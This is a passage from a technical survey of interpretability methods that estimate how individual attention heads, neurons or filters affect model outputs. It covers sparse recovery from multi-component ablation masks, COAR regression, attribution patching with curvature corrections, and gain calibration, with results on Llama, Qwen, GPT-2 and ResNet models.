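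Erramilli's own test of scale used a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. The gradient map predicted held-out responses with an average R² of 0.943 at ε = 5 and 0.818 at ε = 8, where ε is the distance along an estimated direction, not a fraction of a full replacement. The larger step made the predictions worse, as the lemma suggests it can, because the real responses levelled off while the gradient estimates kept growing.

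Backup heads create a different kind of gap. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components compensated for about 70% of a removed component's contribution, leaving a measured effect of about 30%. That 30% is the correct finite effect of the removal, but it understates what the component does in the undisturbed network.

With ε fixed, density is the main remaining control. Bair and colleagues, who set heads to zero, assume that the effects of the few important heads roughly add and treat interactions as noise. They warn that removing too many heads damages the whole model and hides individual contributions. In an extreme case from their results, removing either of two second-layer heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowers accuracy by 81 points, averaged over GSM8K and a second arithmetic test. An additive map predicts a loss of 162 points for removing both, which is impossible, and any mask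 that includes either one leaves little accuracy for the other heads to affect. If masks select heads at random, about 4% of masks include at least one of the two at a density of 2%, and about 19% do at a density of 10%.

Analysts don't yet have a formula for choosing the combination of scale and density on a real network. Erramilli varied scale, noise and the number of measurements separately, but didn't estimate L or τ or map the error over scale and density together. The experiments therefore don't show which combination is best, or whether it is close to the one that minimises the bound. Bair and colleagues chose their densities by trial, keeping the setting that found the most damaging heads. For Llama-3.1-8B they used 1% for swearing and code, 2% for maths and 5% for rhyming, so even in one model the number of heads removed at once ranged from about 10 to 51.

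## Can a few interventions on many components replace probing them one by one?

Suppose only one of seven components affects the readout, and removing it lowers the Bob–Alice margin by 2. Testing the components separately could take seven masks, but three are enough. We number the components from 1 to 7 and write each number as a sum of 1, 2 and 4, as in binary. The first mask removes every component whose sum includes a 1, the second removes those that include a 2, and the third removes those that include a 4.

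| Components removed | Drop if 5 is active | Drop if 7 is active | Drop if 1 and 6 are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the margin drops for the masks that stand for 1 and 4 but not for the mask that stands for 2, the active component is number 1 + 4 = 5. Each component produces a different pattern of drops, so the analyst can identify any single active component.

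The design fails when two components are active. If components 1 and 6 each have an effect of 2, every mask removes exactly one of them and every response is 2, as it would be if only component 7 were active. Components 2 and 5 would give the same responses, as would 3 and 4. One more mask can't separate all four explanations, because it could only lower the margin by 0, 2 or 4, but two more masks can. Removing 1, 2 and 4 lowers the margin by 0 if component 7 is responsible and by 2 otherwise. Removing 1, 2 and 6 then lowers it by 4 for components 1 and 6, 2 for components 2 and 5, and 0 for components 3 and 4.

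That makes five masks, which is hardly better than seven. The saving is larger when there are many components and only a few matter.

In matrix terms, the columns of A for components 1 and 6 add up to the column for component 7. Two maps give the same readings when their difference z satisfies Az = 0. If each map has at most k active components, z has at most 2k nonzero entries. The masks can therefore distinguish all such maps only if every set of 2k columns is linearly independent, which requires at least 2k masks.

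### How many masks are enough?

There are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose five heads from the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. If every mask gave a yes-or-no answer that ruled out half of the remaining choices, 44 masks would identify the set. This number of halvings grows roughly in proportion to

k·log(n/k),

the usual rule of thumb in compressed sensing. For k = 5 and n = 1,024, the formula gives 27 with natural logarithms. Doubling the number of heads in the model adds only 3 or 4 to this figure, while doubling the number of important heads raises it to 46.

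The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the application. Schreiber, Nair and colleagues (2021) found theirs by trial in *Accelerating in-silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing*. They estimated how every possible one-letter mutation in a DNA sequence would change a model's prediction, which normally takes three runs per position. Their method mixes many mutations into each measurement, and they increased the number of measurements until the results almost perfectly matched those of the ordinary method on a random sequence. An analyst can set the constant for an effect map the same way, but needs at least one exhaustive map for comparison.

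### Solving for a map with few large entries

With fewer masks than components, many maps fit the readings perfectly, so ordinary least squares can't choose between them. Sparse recovery looks for a map in which a few entries do most of the work. A common method is Lasso, which minimises

(1/2m)·‖y − β₀ − Ax‖² + λ·‖x‖₁.

Here m is the number of masks, β₀ is a constant fitted along with the map, and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the effects' absolute values. The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises a large ‖x‖₁.

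A standard algorithm for Lasso starts with every effect at zero and updates one component at a time. It subtracts what the other components' current estimates predict, finds the effect that best fits the remainder, and moves that effect towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping if it reaches zero. It cycles through the components until the estimates stop changing.

This shrinkage removes small effects, but it also makes the estimates of large ones too small. For a component that appears in a share ρ of the masks, and whose column is uncorrelated with the others, the reduction is λ/(ρ(1 − ρ)). With λ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.02, this is about 0.5 in the readout's units, which hardly matters for an effect of 28 percentage points but would erase an effect of 0.4. An analyst who needs accurate sizes as well as a ranking can refit the components with nonzero estimates without the penalty.

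Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds the map by adding one component at a time. We can illustrate this with the five masks from the example, but with an effect of 3 for component 1 and an effect of 2 for component 6.

| Components removed | Response | Left after fitting component 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3 | −0.67 |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 3 | −0.67 |
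| 1, 2, 6 | 5 | 1.33 |

OMP first scores how well each component's column matches the responses. It adds the responses of the masks that include the component and divides the sum by the square root of the number of those masks. Component 1 scores highest, at 11/√3 = 6.4, followed by component 2 at 5.8 and component 6 at 5.2. OMP selects component 1 and fits its effect by least squares, which gives 3.67. This estimate is too high because component 6 contributed to the last response.

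The algorithm then subtracts the fitted prediction and scores the components again on the residual, where component 6 now scores highest. OMP refits both selected components together, which corrects their effects to 3 and 2 and leaves no residual. Real data always leaves some residual, so the analyst must decide when to stop, usually by choosing the number of components that best predicts the measurements from a separate set of masks.

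OMP can go wrong even when the readings contain enough information. If both effects had been 2, components 1, 2 and 6 would have tied in the first round. Choosing component 2 would have led to component 5 in the next round, and that pair doesn't fit the readings. Guarantees for OMP and Lasso therefore require the columns to be more distinct than they need to be for the solution to be unique.

### What the guarantee depends on

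Erramilli takes the standard guarantee from the compressed-sensing literature. It applies to a close relative of Lasso that finds the map with the smallest ‖x‖₁ whose predictions lie within a distance η of the readings. If the residual w is no longer than η and the columns are distinct enough, the estimated map x̂ satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ C₀η + C₁σₖ(x)₁/√k.

C₀ and C₁ are constants that depend on the masks, and σₖ(x)₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the effects, leaving out the k largest. The bound therefore has one term for measurement error and another for treating the map as having only k entries.

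The term for small entries can be large even when each entry is negligible. Suppose five of 1,024 heads have large effects and each of the others changes accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The small effects sum to 101.9 points, and dividing by √5 gives 46 points before multiplying by C₁. That is more than the effect of the top maths head in Llama-3.1-8B. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error may be far smaller. For the bound to be useful, though, the small effects must have a small total, in addition to there being few large ones.

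The measurement error term w includes interactions between components. Schreiber and colleagues point out that exact recovery is guaranteed only for linear models, so they applied compressed sensing to one convolution layer at a time, because a convolution is linear, and handled the nonlinear steps separately. An analyst who removes heads throughout a transformer and measures accuracy at the end can't divide the network this way, so the guarantee depends on the heads' effects being nearly additive.

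### Finding heads in Llama and Qwen

Bair and colleagues applied Lasso to six instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for heads that matter for maths (GSM8K), code (MBPP, a set of short Python tasks), swearing and rhyming. Each mask set the outputs of a small share of the heads to zero.

They compared two ways of choosing the masks. Bernoulli sampling removes each head with a fixed probability. If that probability is 2%, about 13% of the heads would appear in none of 100 masks, so the analyst would learn nothing about them. Stratified sampling makes every head appear about equally often, which here means about twice. On GSM8K, removing the top five heads found by a stratified search with 100 masks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 48.4 points, compared with 39.5 points for a Bernoulli search with 200 masks.

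The main results come from stratified searches with 100 or 200 masks. The table gives the average loss after removing the top five heads, with the standard deviation over three runs. The losses are in percentage points, except for swearing, where they are percentages of the original number of swear words.

| Model | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 11.7 ± 3.8 | 80.0 ± 6.0 | 18.3 ± 4.5 |
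| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 ± 6.5 | 10.4 ± 5.9 | 36.0 ± 16.0 | 20.1 ± 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 ± 6.9 | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 73.0 ± 25.0 | 32.7 ± 7.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3 ± 4.7 | 36.0 ± 0.0 | 32.6 ± 30.2 | 30.1 ± 10.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 ± 4.4 | 34.9 ± 4.1 | 61.2 ± 29.7 | 27.7 ± 10.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.7 ± 9.2 | 49.0 ± 4.3 | 21.8 ± 7.2 | 17.4 ± 1.3 |

These are large losses for five heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 6.0 points on average and MBPP accuracy by 1.2. Removing the heads that the search found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a second arithmetic test by 60.2 points, and removing those it found with MBPP lowered accuracy on HumanEval, another coding test, by 15.9.

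Baseline scores matter when comparing models. The intact Qwen-2.5-14B solved only 36.0% of the MBPP tasks, so a loss of 36.0 points means it solved none after the intervention. It also scored 45.8% on GSM8K, well below the 63.5% for Qwen-2.5-3B. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at school maths, so its score probably depends partly on the format of its answers, and intervening on a head can lower the score by disrupting that format.

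Accuracy on four unrelated benchmarks fell much less, by 0.1 to 3.7 points on average. But Bair and colleagues had first filtered out what they call universal heads, whose removal damages many tasks at once. They found a few of these in every Llama model and in the two larger Qwen models, mostly in the first two layers. Llama-3.1-8B has three, and removing any one lowers the average on the unrelated benchmarks by 13 to 38 points. With one of the three removed, the model repeated a single sentence on maths problems and answered every MBPP task with the same prime-testing function. The search alone doesn't distinguish a head that does maths from one the model needs to write anything coherent, so tests on other tasks are also necessary.

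### Is the search 50 times cheaper?

Bair and colleagues state that their method needs up to 50 times fewer evaluations than greedy search for comparable accuracy. That ratio comes from comparing 100 masks with the 5,120 evaluations of a five-round greedy search. A single sweep takes 1,024 evaluations, about ten times as many as the 100 masks. When the stratified search used 200 masks, it needed about 26 times fewer evaluations than the five-round search and about 5 times fewer than the single sweep.

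| Task in Llama-3.1-8B | Greedy, 5,120 | Single sweep, 1,024 | Bernoulli masks | Stratified masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.4 | 47.9 | 39.5 (200) | 48.4 (100) |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.4 (200) | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (400) | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 28.3 (100) | 34.5 (100) |

The entries are losses after removing the top five heads, with the number of masks in brackets. The stratified search roughly matched the single sweep on maths and code, did much better on swearing, and did worse on rhyming. It never matched greedy search, though it came close on swearing.

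The maths result in this comparison was lucky. With 100 masks, the average loss over three runs was 40.6 points, and another run in the same paper gave 34.1. With 300 masks, the average rose to 52.4, close to greedy search, although another run with 300 masks reached only 41.1. If 300 masks is the fairer number to use, the reduction is about 17-fold relative to greedy search and 3.4-fold relative to the single sweep.

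These counts also leave out the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at densities of 1%, 2% and 5%. Running all nine combinations takes 1,800 masks, more than the single sweep. Extending the smaller sets of masks instead of starting afresh could cut this to 900. Knowing the right settings in advance would restore the saving, but the best ones differed between models and between tasks.

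### Do different searches find the same heads?

Masking the five heads a search selects can do a lot of damage even if they aren't the five that matter most. To test whether the stratified search found the top five on GSM8K, Bair and colleagues compared its results with the single sweep's ranking, which they treated as correct. With 100 masks, the search recovered an average of 33% of the sweep's top five heads, or between one and two of them. The share rose to 40% with 200 masks and 53% with 300.

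The paper attributes the low recall to only two heads having large effects. Removing both lowers GSM8K accuracy by 35 points, while the other heads on either list have smaller effects and less stable ranks. The lists for Llama-3.1-8B support this explanation. All four search methods returned both maths heads, but they agreed on exactly one head for each of the other tasks. For code, greedy search and the single sweep shared only one of their top five heads. Part of the low recall therefore comes from the reference list, which is unreliable below the top places.

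The design of the masks accounts for some of the rest. With 100 masks at a density of 2%, each head appears in about two masks. If the heads are spread at random, nearly one in five shares both of its masks with another head, which gives the two heads identical columns. At 1%, the lowest density Bair and colleagues recommend, each head appears in just one of the 100 masks, so the ten or so heads in each mask all have the same column. Using 300 masks at 2% would give each head about six appearances and practically eliminate the duplicates.

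Each mask also removes about 20 heads, so the effects of the other 19 obscure the effect of the one of interest. Removing five random heads lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8, so removing 20 might lower it by about 24 points, give or take 12, if effects add. Averaging two such masks leaves an uncertainty of about 8 points, which is small enough to detect a head whose removal lowers accuracy by 28 points but not one whose removal lowers it by 5.

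So the method is good at finding one or two dominant heads quickly, but the other heads it lists need separate tests. Outside work supports the two maths heads. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues had already identified both in Llama-3.1-8B and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

The dominant heads are necessary for maths but not sufficient, because much of the remaining computation happens elsewhere in the network. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept these task-specific heads but removed most of the others, and the model performed poorly.

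Some tasks may have no short list of important heads. Bair and colleagues also tried WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top five heads for each subject lowered accuracy by 0.5, 3.2 and 2.6 points, and none of the search methods produced a large drop. In the smaller Llama models, however, removing a single first-layer head could lower accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to near random guessing while leaving most other tasks nearly unchanged. Since both tests are multiple-choice, this head may matter more for the format than for any particular subject.

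### A test against a complete map

Erramilli tested sparse recovery on a transformer small enough to patch exhaustively. He trained it on sequences from two independent hidden Markov models (HMMs), which generate visible symbols from a hidden state that changes at random from step to step. Erramilli defined 32 components, one for each combination of layer and token position, and patched them one at a time to produce a reference map.

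The map's four largest entries held 98.4% of its squared norm, the sum of the squared effects. For k = 4 and n = 32, the k·log(n/k) rule gives an estimate of about 8 masks. Using 12 masks, OMP kept four components and recovered a map that had a correlation of 0.989 with the reference map. Its predictions for held-out masks had an R² of 0.935.

Erramilli compared OMP with ridge regression, which penalises squared effects and so shrinks them all without setting any to zero. Ridge needed 32 masks to reach a similar held-out R² of 0.933, and its correlation with the reference map was 0.962. Both methods used the same kind of measurement, so the comparison shows that OMP needed fewer masks because it assumes a few large effects.

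The count of 12 masks, though, leaves out the separate validation masks Erramilli used to decide how many components OMP should keep. Erramilli didn't report how many there were in this experiment, but a later experiment on the same model used 24. If this one did too, OMP needed 36 masks before the final test, more than the 32 it takes to patch every component. The analyst could avoid using most of these extra masks by fixing the number of components in advance or by cross-validating on the fitting masks, which means repeatedly fitting the map to some of them and testing it on the others.

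The result therefore supports the idea that interventions on many components can recover individual effects more than it supports the claim that they require far fewer readings. OMP recovered an almost complete map from 12 readings, but in a model where the correct answer was available and the effects were nearly additive. With only 32 components, logarithmic scaling makes little difference to the number of readings needed.

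### When the masks outnumber the components

Masks that change many components can also be useful when they don't reduce the number of interventions. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduced COAR (component attribution via regression). COAR removes a random subset of the components and records the output, repeats this many times, then fits an effect for each component by ordinary linear regression. It doesn't assume the map is sparse, so it generally needs more masks than components.

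The main tests used image classifiers. The readout was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, and removing a component meant setting its weights to zero.

| Network and dataset | Components | Share removed per mask | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 200,000 |

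COAR fits a separate map for every image, but the images can share masks. Shah and colleagues then removed new random subsets of components and correlated the predicted outputs with the measured ones. The average correlation was 0.65 on ResNet-50 with 5% of the filters removed. Predictions made by adding up the measured effects of removing each filter alone had an average correlation of 0.34.

The single-filter measurements did poorly because they capture each filter's effect in an otherwise intact network, while each test removed about 1,100 filters at once. Regression estimates what a filter contributes when many others are missing too. The test masks came from the same distribution as the fitting masks, which favoured COAR, but COAR also outperformed the alternatives when the researchers removed larger or smaller shares of the filters. On ResNet-18, its correlation fell only from 0.74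 to 0.68 when they raised the share from 10% to 15%. COAR still beat the alternatives with one-half to one-fifth as many masks.

A correlation of 0.65 means that a linear map accounts for about 42% of the variation in the output (0.65 squared), even after the best rescaling. That was still accurate enough to choose useful edits. Shah and colleagues compared each filter's effects on target images with its effects on other images, and found eight filters in ResNet-50 whose removal lowered accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing overall accuracy. In a ResNet-18 trained with a planted visual trigger that caused misclassifications, removing 25 filters raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 37% to 84%.

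Later methods keep the regression on random ablations but make different assumptions about the map. Bair and colleagues assume sparsity to reduce the number of masks, while SPEX and ProxySPEX also estimate the joint effects of components.

Researchers still probe components one by one. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for heads whose removal improves a model. They removed each head separately, then tested all pairs and triples of the ten most promising, which takes 672 single tests and 165 joint ones for Llama-3.2-3B. They chose the best set on one group of questions and measured its effect on another. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 13.1 points for SmolLM3 on arithmetic but by less than 3 points in nine of the others.

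Gains that small would be hard to detect with 100 masks that each remove 20 heads and use 100 questions. The single tests used up to 2,000 questions each and left every other head in place, so they could detect much smaller effects. But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the first round can discard heads whose removal helps only in combination with others.

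## What does access to gradients add, and when do its estimates fail?

An analyst who can calculate gradients can get a first effect map without using masks. One backward pass estimates the effect of every component, whether there are 32 or 3 million. But these estimates are for small changes, and the effects of full-sized changes can differ from them several-fold.

### One pass for every component

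A network computes its readout in a series of simple steps. The backward pass goes through these steps in reverse, multiplying by each step's rate of change. By the time it reaches the first layer, it has computed the slope of the readout with respect to every activation.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, uses these slopes to estimate effects. Suppose a head's output has two numbers (in GPT-2-small it has 64). If the readout's slopes with respect to these numbers are 0.5 and −0.2, and patching would change the numbers by 2 and 1, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Repeating this calculation for all 144 heads takes almost no time, because the same backward pass supplies all the slopes.

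With access to gradients, A in the equation y = Ax + w is the identity matrix. Erramilli points out that the residual w is zero on the measured prompts because the gradient is the local effect by definition. This leaves nothing to solve for. The equation becomes useful again when the analyst asks whether the map predicts the effect of a full-sized intervention, because the gradient contains no information about that.

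### What each kind of access provides

| Access | What the analyst gets | Cost | What it can't provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-only, one component per mask | The effect of each full-sized change | n passes per prompt | Joint effects |
| Forward-only, many components per mask | The additive map that best fits the responses | Fewer than n passes per prompt if few effects are large | A reliable map from few masks when many effects matter |
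| Gradients | The local effect of every component | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair | Effects of full-sized changes |
| Gradients and Hessian-vector products (HVPs) | Curvature at the start of each change | About three times a backward pass for each product | Curvature further along the change, unless the analyst runs more products |
| Gradients and some real interventions | A gradient map corrected for full-sized changes | The gradient, plus a few to a few hundred masks | A repair for errors that follow no shared pattern |

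Computing gradients requires the model's weights and enough memory for a backward pass. A forward pass can discard most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. In Llama-3.1-8B, storing one two-byte number for each of the 14,336 neurons in all 32 layers takes about 0.9 MB per token. That comes to 9 GB for an answer of 10,000 tokens, and the backward pass needs other values too. Analysts can recompute activations instead of storing them, which saves memory but takes longer.

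The readout must also be differentiable, which rules out the scores for generated answers and tool use mentioned earlier, as well as grades from a human or another model. The analyst can sometimes substitute a smoother readout. In an experiment on refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, Erramilli compared the log-probabilities of four typical refusal openings with those of four compliant openings, instead of generating replies and judging them. This substitute is smooth and takes little compute, but a model can open with an apology and then comply, so the resulting map may not describe refusals as a reader would judge them.

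### How a gradient misses an effect

Gradient scores can identify the right components without accurately estimating the size of their effects. Syed, Rager and Conmy reported in 2024 that attribution patching outperformed automated circuit discovery, an earlier method of searching for circuits, but this doesn't show that its effect estimates are accurate.

Attention can cause large errors in gradient estimates. Suppose a later head divides its attention between two tokens. The weight on the first token is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between the tokens' scores. At s = 5 the weight is 0.993. If patching an earlier head changes s to −5, the weight drops to 0.007, a fall of 0.987. But the curve is nearly flat at s = 5, with a slope of 0.0066, so the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.066, about 15 times too small.

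Zhang and Wang use a Taylor expansion to split this kind of error into two parts:

true effect − gradient estimate = ½δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

Here δ is the change in the component's activation and H is the Hessian of the readout at the starting point. The term ½δᵀHδ accounts for curvature at the start, and Φ(δ) is the higher-order remainder. If the Hessian's rate of change along the path is at most L₃, then |Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6. In the attention example, the missing fall is 0.92, with 0.33 due to curvature at the start and 0.59 due to Φ(δ).

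The error is small for many components. In four models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters, the median error for attention heads was 4% to 7%. The estimates were better still for sparse-autoencoder features at two layers of GPT-2-small, where they correlated at 0.9996 or higher with the patching results. One feature usually changes the residual stream only slightly, which probably explains why a straight line fits so well. The errors of up to 69% mentioned earlier are only for the five most important components in each task.

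### Where does the curvature come from?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and little from the patched unit. Their method almost guarantees this result for attention heads, because they patched each head's output. The model then multiplies that output by a matrix and adds it to the residual stream. Both steps are linear, so any curvature has to arise later in the network.

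For MLP neurons, the paper's own results suggest instead that most of the error for neuron inputs comes from the activation function. A neuron applies an activation function f to its input z, and the analyst can patch either z or the output f(z). Both patches act through the same downstream network, so their errors should be similar if that network is the main source. However, the median error in Pythia-410M was 35.2% for inputs and 4.3% for outputs, and in Pythia-2.8B it was 35.4% and 6.2%.

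Zhang and Wang based their conclusion on a comparison with f″(z), the curvature of the activation function. It had a correlation of only 0.04 with the curvature measured through the whole network, and using ½f″(z)δ² as a correction produced errors above 750%. But the chain rule gives the full curvature as

M″·f′(z)² + M′·f″(z),

where M′ and M″ are the slope and curvature of the readout with respect to the neuron's output. The local curvature affects the readout only after multiplication by M′, which can be large, small or negative. A correction that leaves out M′ would fail even if all the curvature came from f.

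This dispute matters more for explaining the error than for fixing it, because an HVP taken through the whole network includes both terms, and the analyst doesn't have to know which is larger.

### Adding the curvature

The correction takes two backward passes. The analyst calculates the gradient while keeping a record of the computation, multiplies the gradient by δ to get a single number, and differentiates that number to get Hδ. Multiplying Hδ by ½δ gives the curvature term, which the analyst adds to the gradient estimate. On Pythia-410M, the correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

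If the patch is long, the curvature at its start may be a bad guide to the rest. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into K equal steps and correct each one separately:

estimate = Σₖ [gₖ·δ/K + δᵀHₖδ/(2K²)],

where gₖ and Hₖ are the gradient and Hessian at the start of step k. This reduces the limit on the remaining error to L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), so five steps make it 25 times smaller. The attention example shows the difference.

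| Estimate of the fall in attention | s from 5 to −5 | s from 1 to −9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 0.07 | 1.97 |
| With curvature, one step | 0.39 | 6.51 |
| True value | 0.99 | 0.73 |

When s starts at 5, the single correction improves the estimate but still misses more than half of the fall, while five steps give the correct value, 0.99. When s starts at 1, the single correction makes a bad estimate much worse, predicting a fall nine times the true one. The same kind of overshoot seems to explain why the correction made the estimate worse in Pythia-410M.

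The next table gives the average error for the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual tasks, the model predicts the next word of a factual statement, and the patches come from a version of the statement with one random token.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
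| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

The correction works very well on two of the IOI rows and hardly at all on the factual ones, where curvature may not be the whole explanation. Zhang and Wang also tested integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points along the patch. With enough points, the resulting estimate equals the true effect exactly. On the Gemma factual task, ten points left an error of 40.57%, almost the same as five corrected steps. On Pythia-410M IOI, 35 points left an error of 18.47%, no better than the 17.26% for ten. When the two methods agree with each other but not with the patch's measured effect, both have probably converged, and the remaining error has another source. For example, the change the analyst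 differentiates might not quite match the change the patch makes.

### Is the correction cheaper than patching?

Integrated gradients takes a lot of compute if the analyst treats every head separately. Using ten integration points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Their single-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the largest models.

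The HVP correction is more usefully compared with patching the heads directly, which takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt and gives the true effects. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, patching takes roughly a thirtieth as long as integrated gradients, or 20 GPU-hours on the same estimate. That is within the range for the HVP correction, which is only approximate, so the correction has no clear advantage over patching for heads.

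Zhang and Wang describe a version of the correction that uses a single HVP for all components, which could take far less computation. The analyst enters the changes for all components together and reads off each one's share of the result, but each share also includes interactions with the other components. For the two heads that can each supply "Bob", the drop in the margin was 0.2a₁² + 0.2a₂² + 1.6a₁a₂. A separate product for each head gives 0.2, the true effect of patching that head alone. The combined product instead gives each head 1.0, so the shares add up to 2.0, the effect of patching both heads.

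An analyst can cancel the interactions by flipping the signs of the changes at random and averaging the results. Each head's share is 1.0 when both signs are positive and −0.6 when one is flipped, which averages to the correct 0.2. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, examined how much noise this leaves in Qwen3-8B. For the median head on the IOI task, the noise from one random product was 77 times the head's own curvature. Reducing the noise to the size of the curvature would require averaging about 6,000 products. Computing a separate product for each of the model's 1,152 heads would take fewer products and give exact values.

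### Choosing which estimates to correct

To save computation, Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the estimates that look unreliable. Their reliability score is

R̃ = |½δᵀHδ| / |gradient estimate|.

A score near 0 means curvature barely changes the estimate, and a score near 1 means it could double the estimate or cancel it. The score is undefined when the gradient estimate is zero, as it is for both heads in the "Bob" example, so such components always count as unreliable.

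A high score can reveal a poor gradient estimate, as it does for head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2-small (counting both from zero), which detects repeated names in the IOI task. Patching this head has an effect of 0.765, the seventh-largest of the 144 heads, but the gradient estimate is 0.174, which ranks 27th. The curvature correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's score is (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang suggest. The corrected estimate is still only about half the true effect, so a high score is a reason to patch the head as well as to correct its estimate.

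The correction hardly changes the overall ranking of heads. Gradient estimates alone found 19 of the top 20 heads for this task, and the correction added the last one.

The score is useful but imprecise as a general warning. On heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

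On GPT-2 IOI, correcting only components with a score above 0.1 produced 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. That saving is hard to achieve in practice because the score's numerator is the correction itself. An analyst who has calculated R̃ for every component already has every single-step correction and can add them all with almost no further computation. The 28% must therefore leave out most of the computation needed for scoring, unless the scores come from a combined product with the interactions mixed in. Flagging components by score makes more sense before the multi-step correction, since the analyst can then reserve the four or more extra steps for the components that need them.

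### Correcting the map with real interventions

Instead of calculating more derivatives, the analyst can make a few full-sized interventions and compare the results with the gradient map. If all the predictions are wrong by about the same factor, one number will fix them. Suppose the map predicts drops of 1, 2 and 3 for three masks, and the measured drops are 0.7, 1.5 and 2.1. The best-fitting factor, or gain, is

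(1 × 0.7 + 2 × 1.5 + 3 × 2.1)/(1² + 2² + 3²) = 10/14 = 0.71.

Multiplying every entry of the map by 0.71 corrects its scale without measuring any component again.

Erramilli tested this on the small transformer trained on two hidden Markov models, using all nine combinations of three batches of sequences and three sets of 128 masks. He kept 32 masks in each set for the final test. At ε = 8, where the gradient map overpredicted, one gain raised the average held-out R² from 0.818 to 0.960. At ε = 5, it raised R² from 0.943 to 0.963. The gain wasn't just fitting one set of sequences, since a gain fitted on two batches worked almost as well on the third, with an R² of 0.959 at ε = 8.

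With only eight masks, the average R² at ε = 8 was 0.948, and with 16 it was 0.955. Sparse recovery by orthogonal matching pursuit reached 0.969, but it used 72 masks for fitting and 24 for choosing the number of components. This is good evidence that a gain can replace most of the measurements in this model. It is less clear whether it can do so in a large language model, since the test used one small network with 32 components, and its error happened to be mostly one of scale.

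### When is one gain enough?

A single gain can't change the order of the components. It would leave head 11 of layer 4 in 27th place in GPT-2-small however many masks the analyst used to fit it. A more flexible correction might have separate gains for different layers or groups of heads. In general, the corrected map has the form

x₀ + θ₁b₁ + … + θᵣbᵣ,

where x₀ is the gradient map, each b is a pattern of corrections chosen in advance, and the analyst fits the numbers θ. For a single gain, r = 1 and b₁ = x₀, which makes the corrected map (1 + θ₁)x₀.

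Erramilli defines the calibration dimension as the smallest number of corrections to the gradient map, r, that brings the error on held-out interventions down to a chosen tolerance. The analyst must list the corrections in order before testing them and can't set the tolerance below the measurement noise. A dimension of zero means the gradient map meets the tolerance without corrections. With noiseless measurements, r corrections require r interventions that distinguish between them, and noise makes extra interventions advisable.

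The analyst therefore fits the correction on some masks, tests it on others, and stops if the error is within the tolerance. If it isn't, the analyst tries a richer correction and keeps it only if it repeatedly lowers the error on held-out masks. The resulting calibration dimension depends on the experiment as well as the network, because it can change with the size of the interventions, the masks and the list of corrections.

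Sometimes no set of gains can correct the gradient map. In the example with two heads that can each supply "Bob", both gradient entries are exactly zero, so they stay zero whatever the gain. Even with a thousand calibration masks, the map would predict no change from removing both heads, which actually lowers the margin by 2.0. Erramilli found the same limit in an artificial system with 64 components, in which he planted two separate effects and two that depended on pairs. Even with 256 low-noise masks, neither one gain nor several raised the held-out R² to 0.5, because the map needed terms for pairs.

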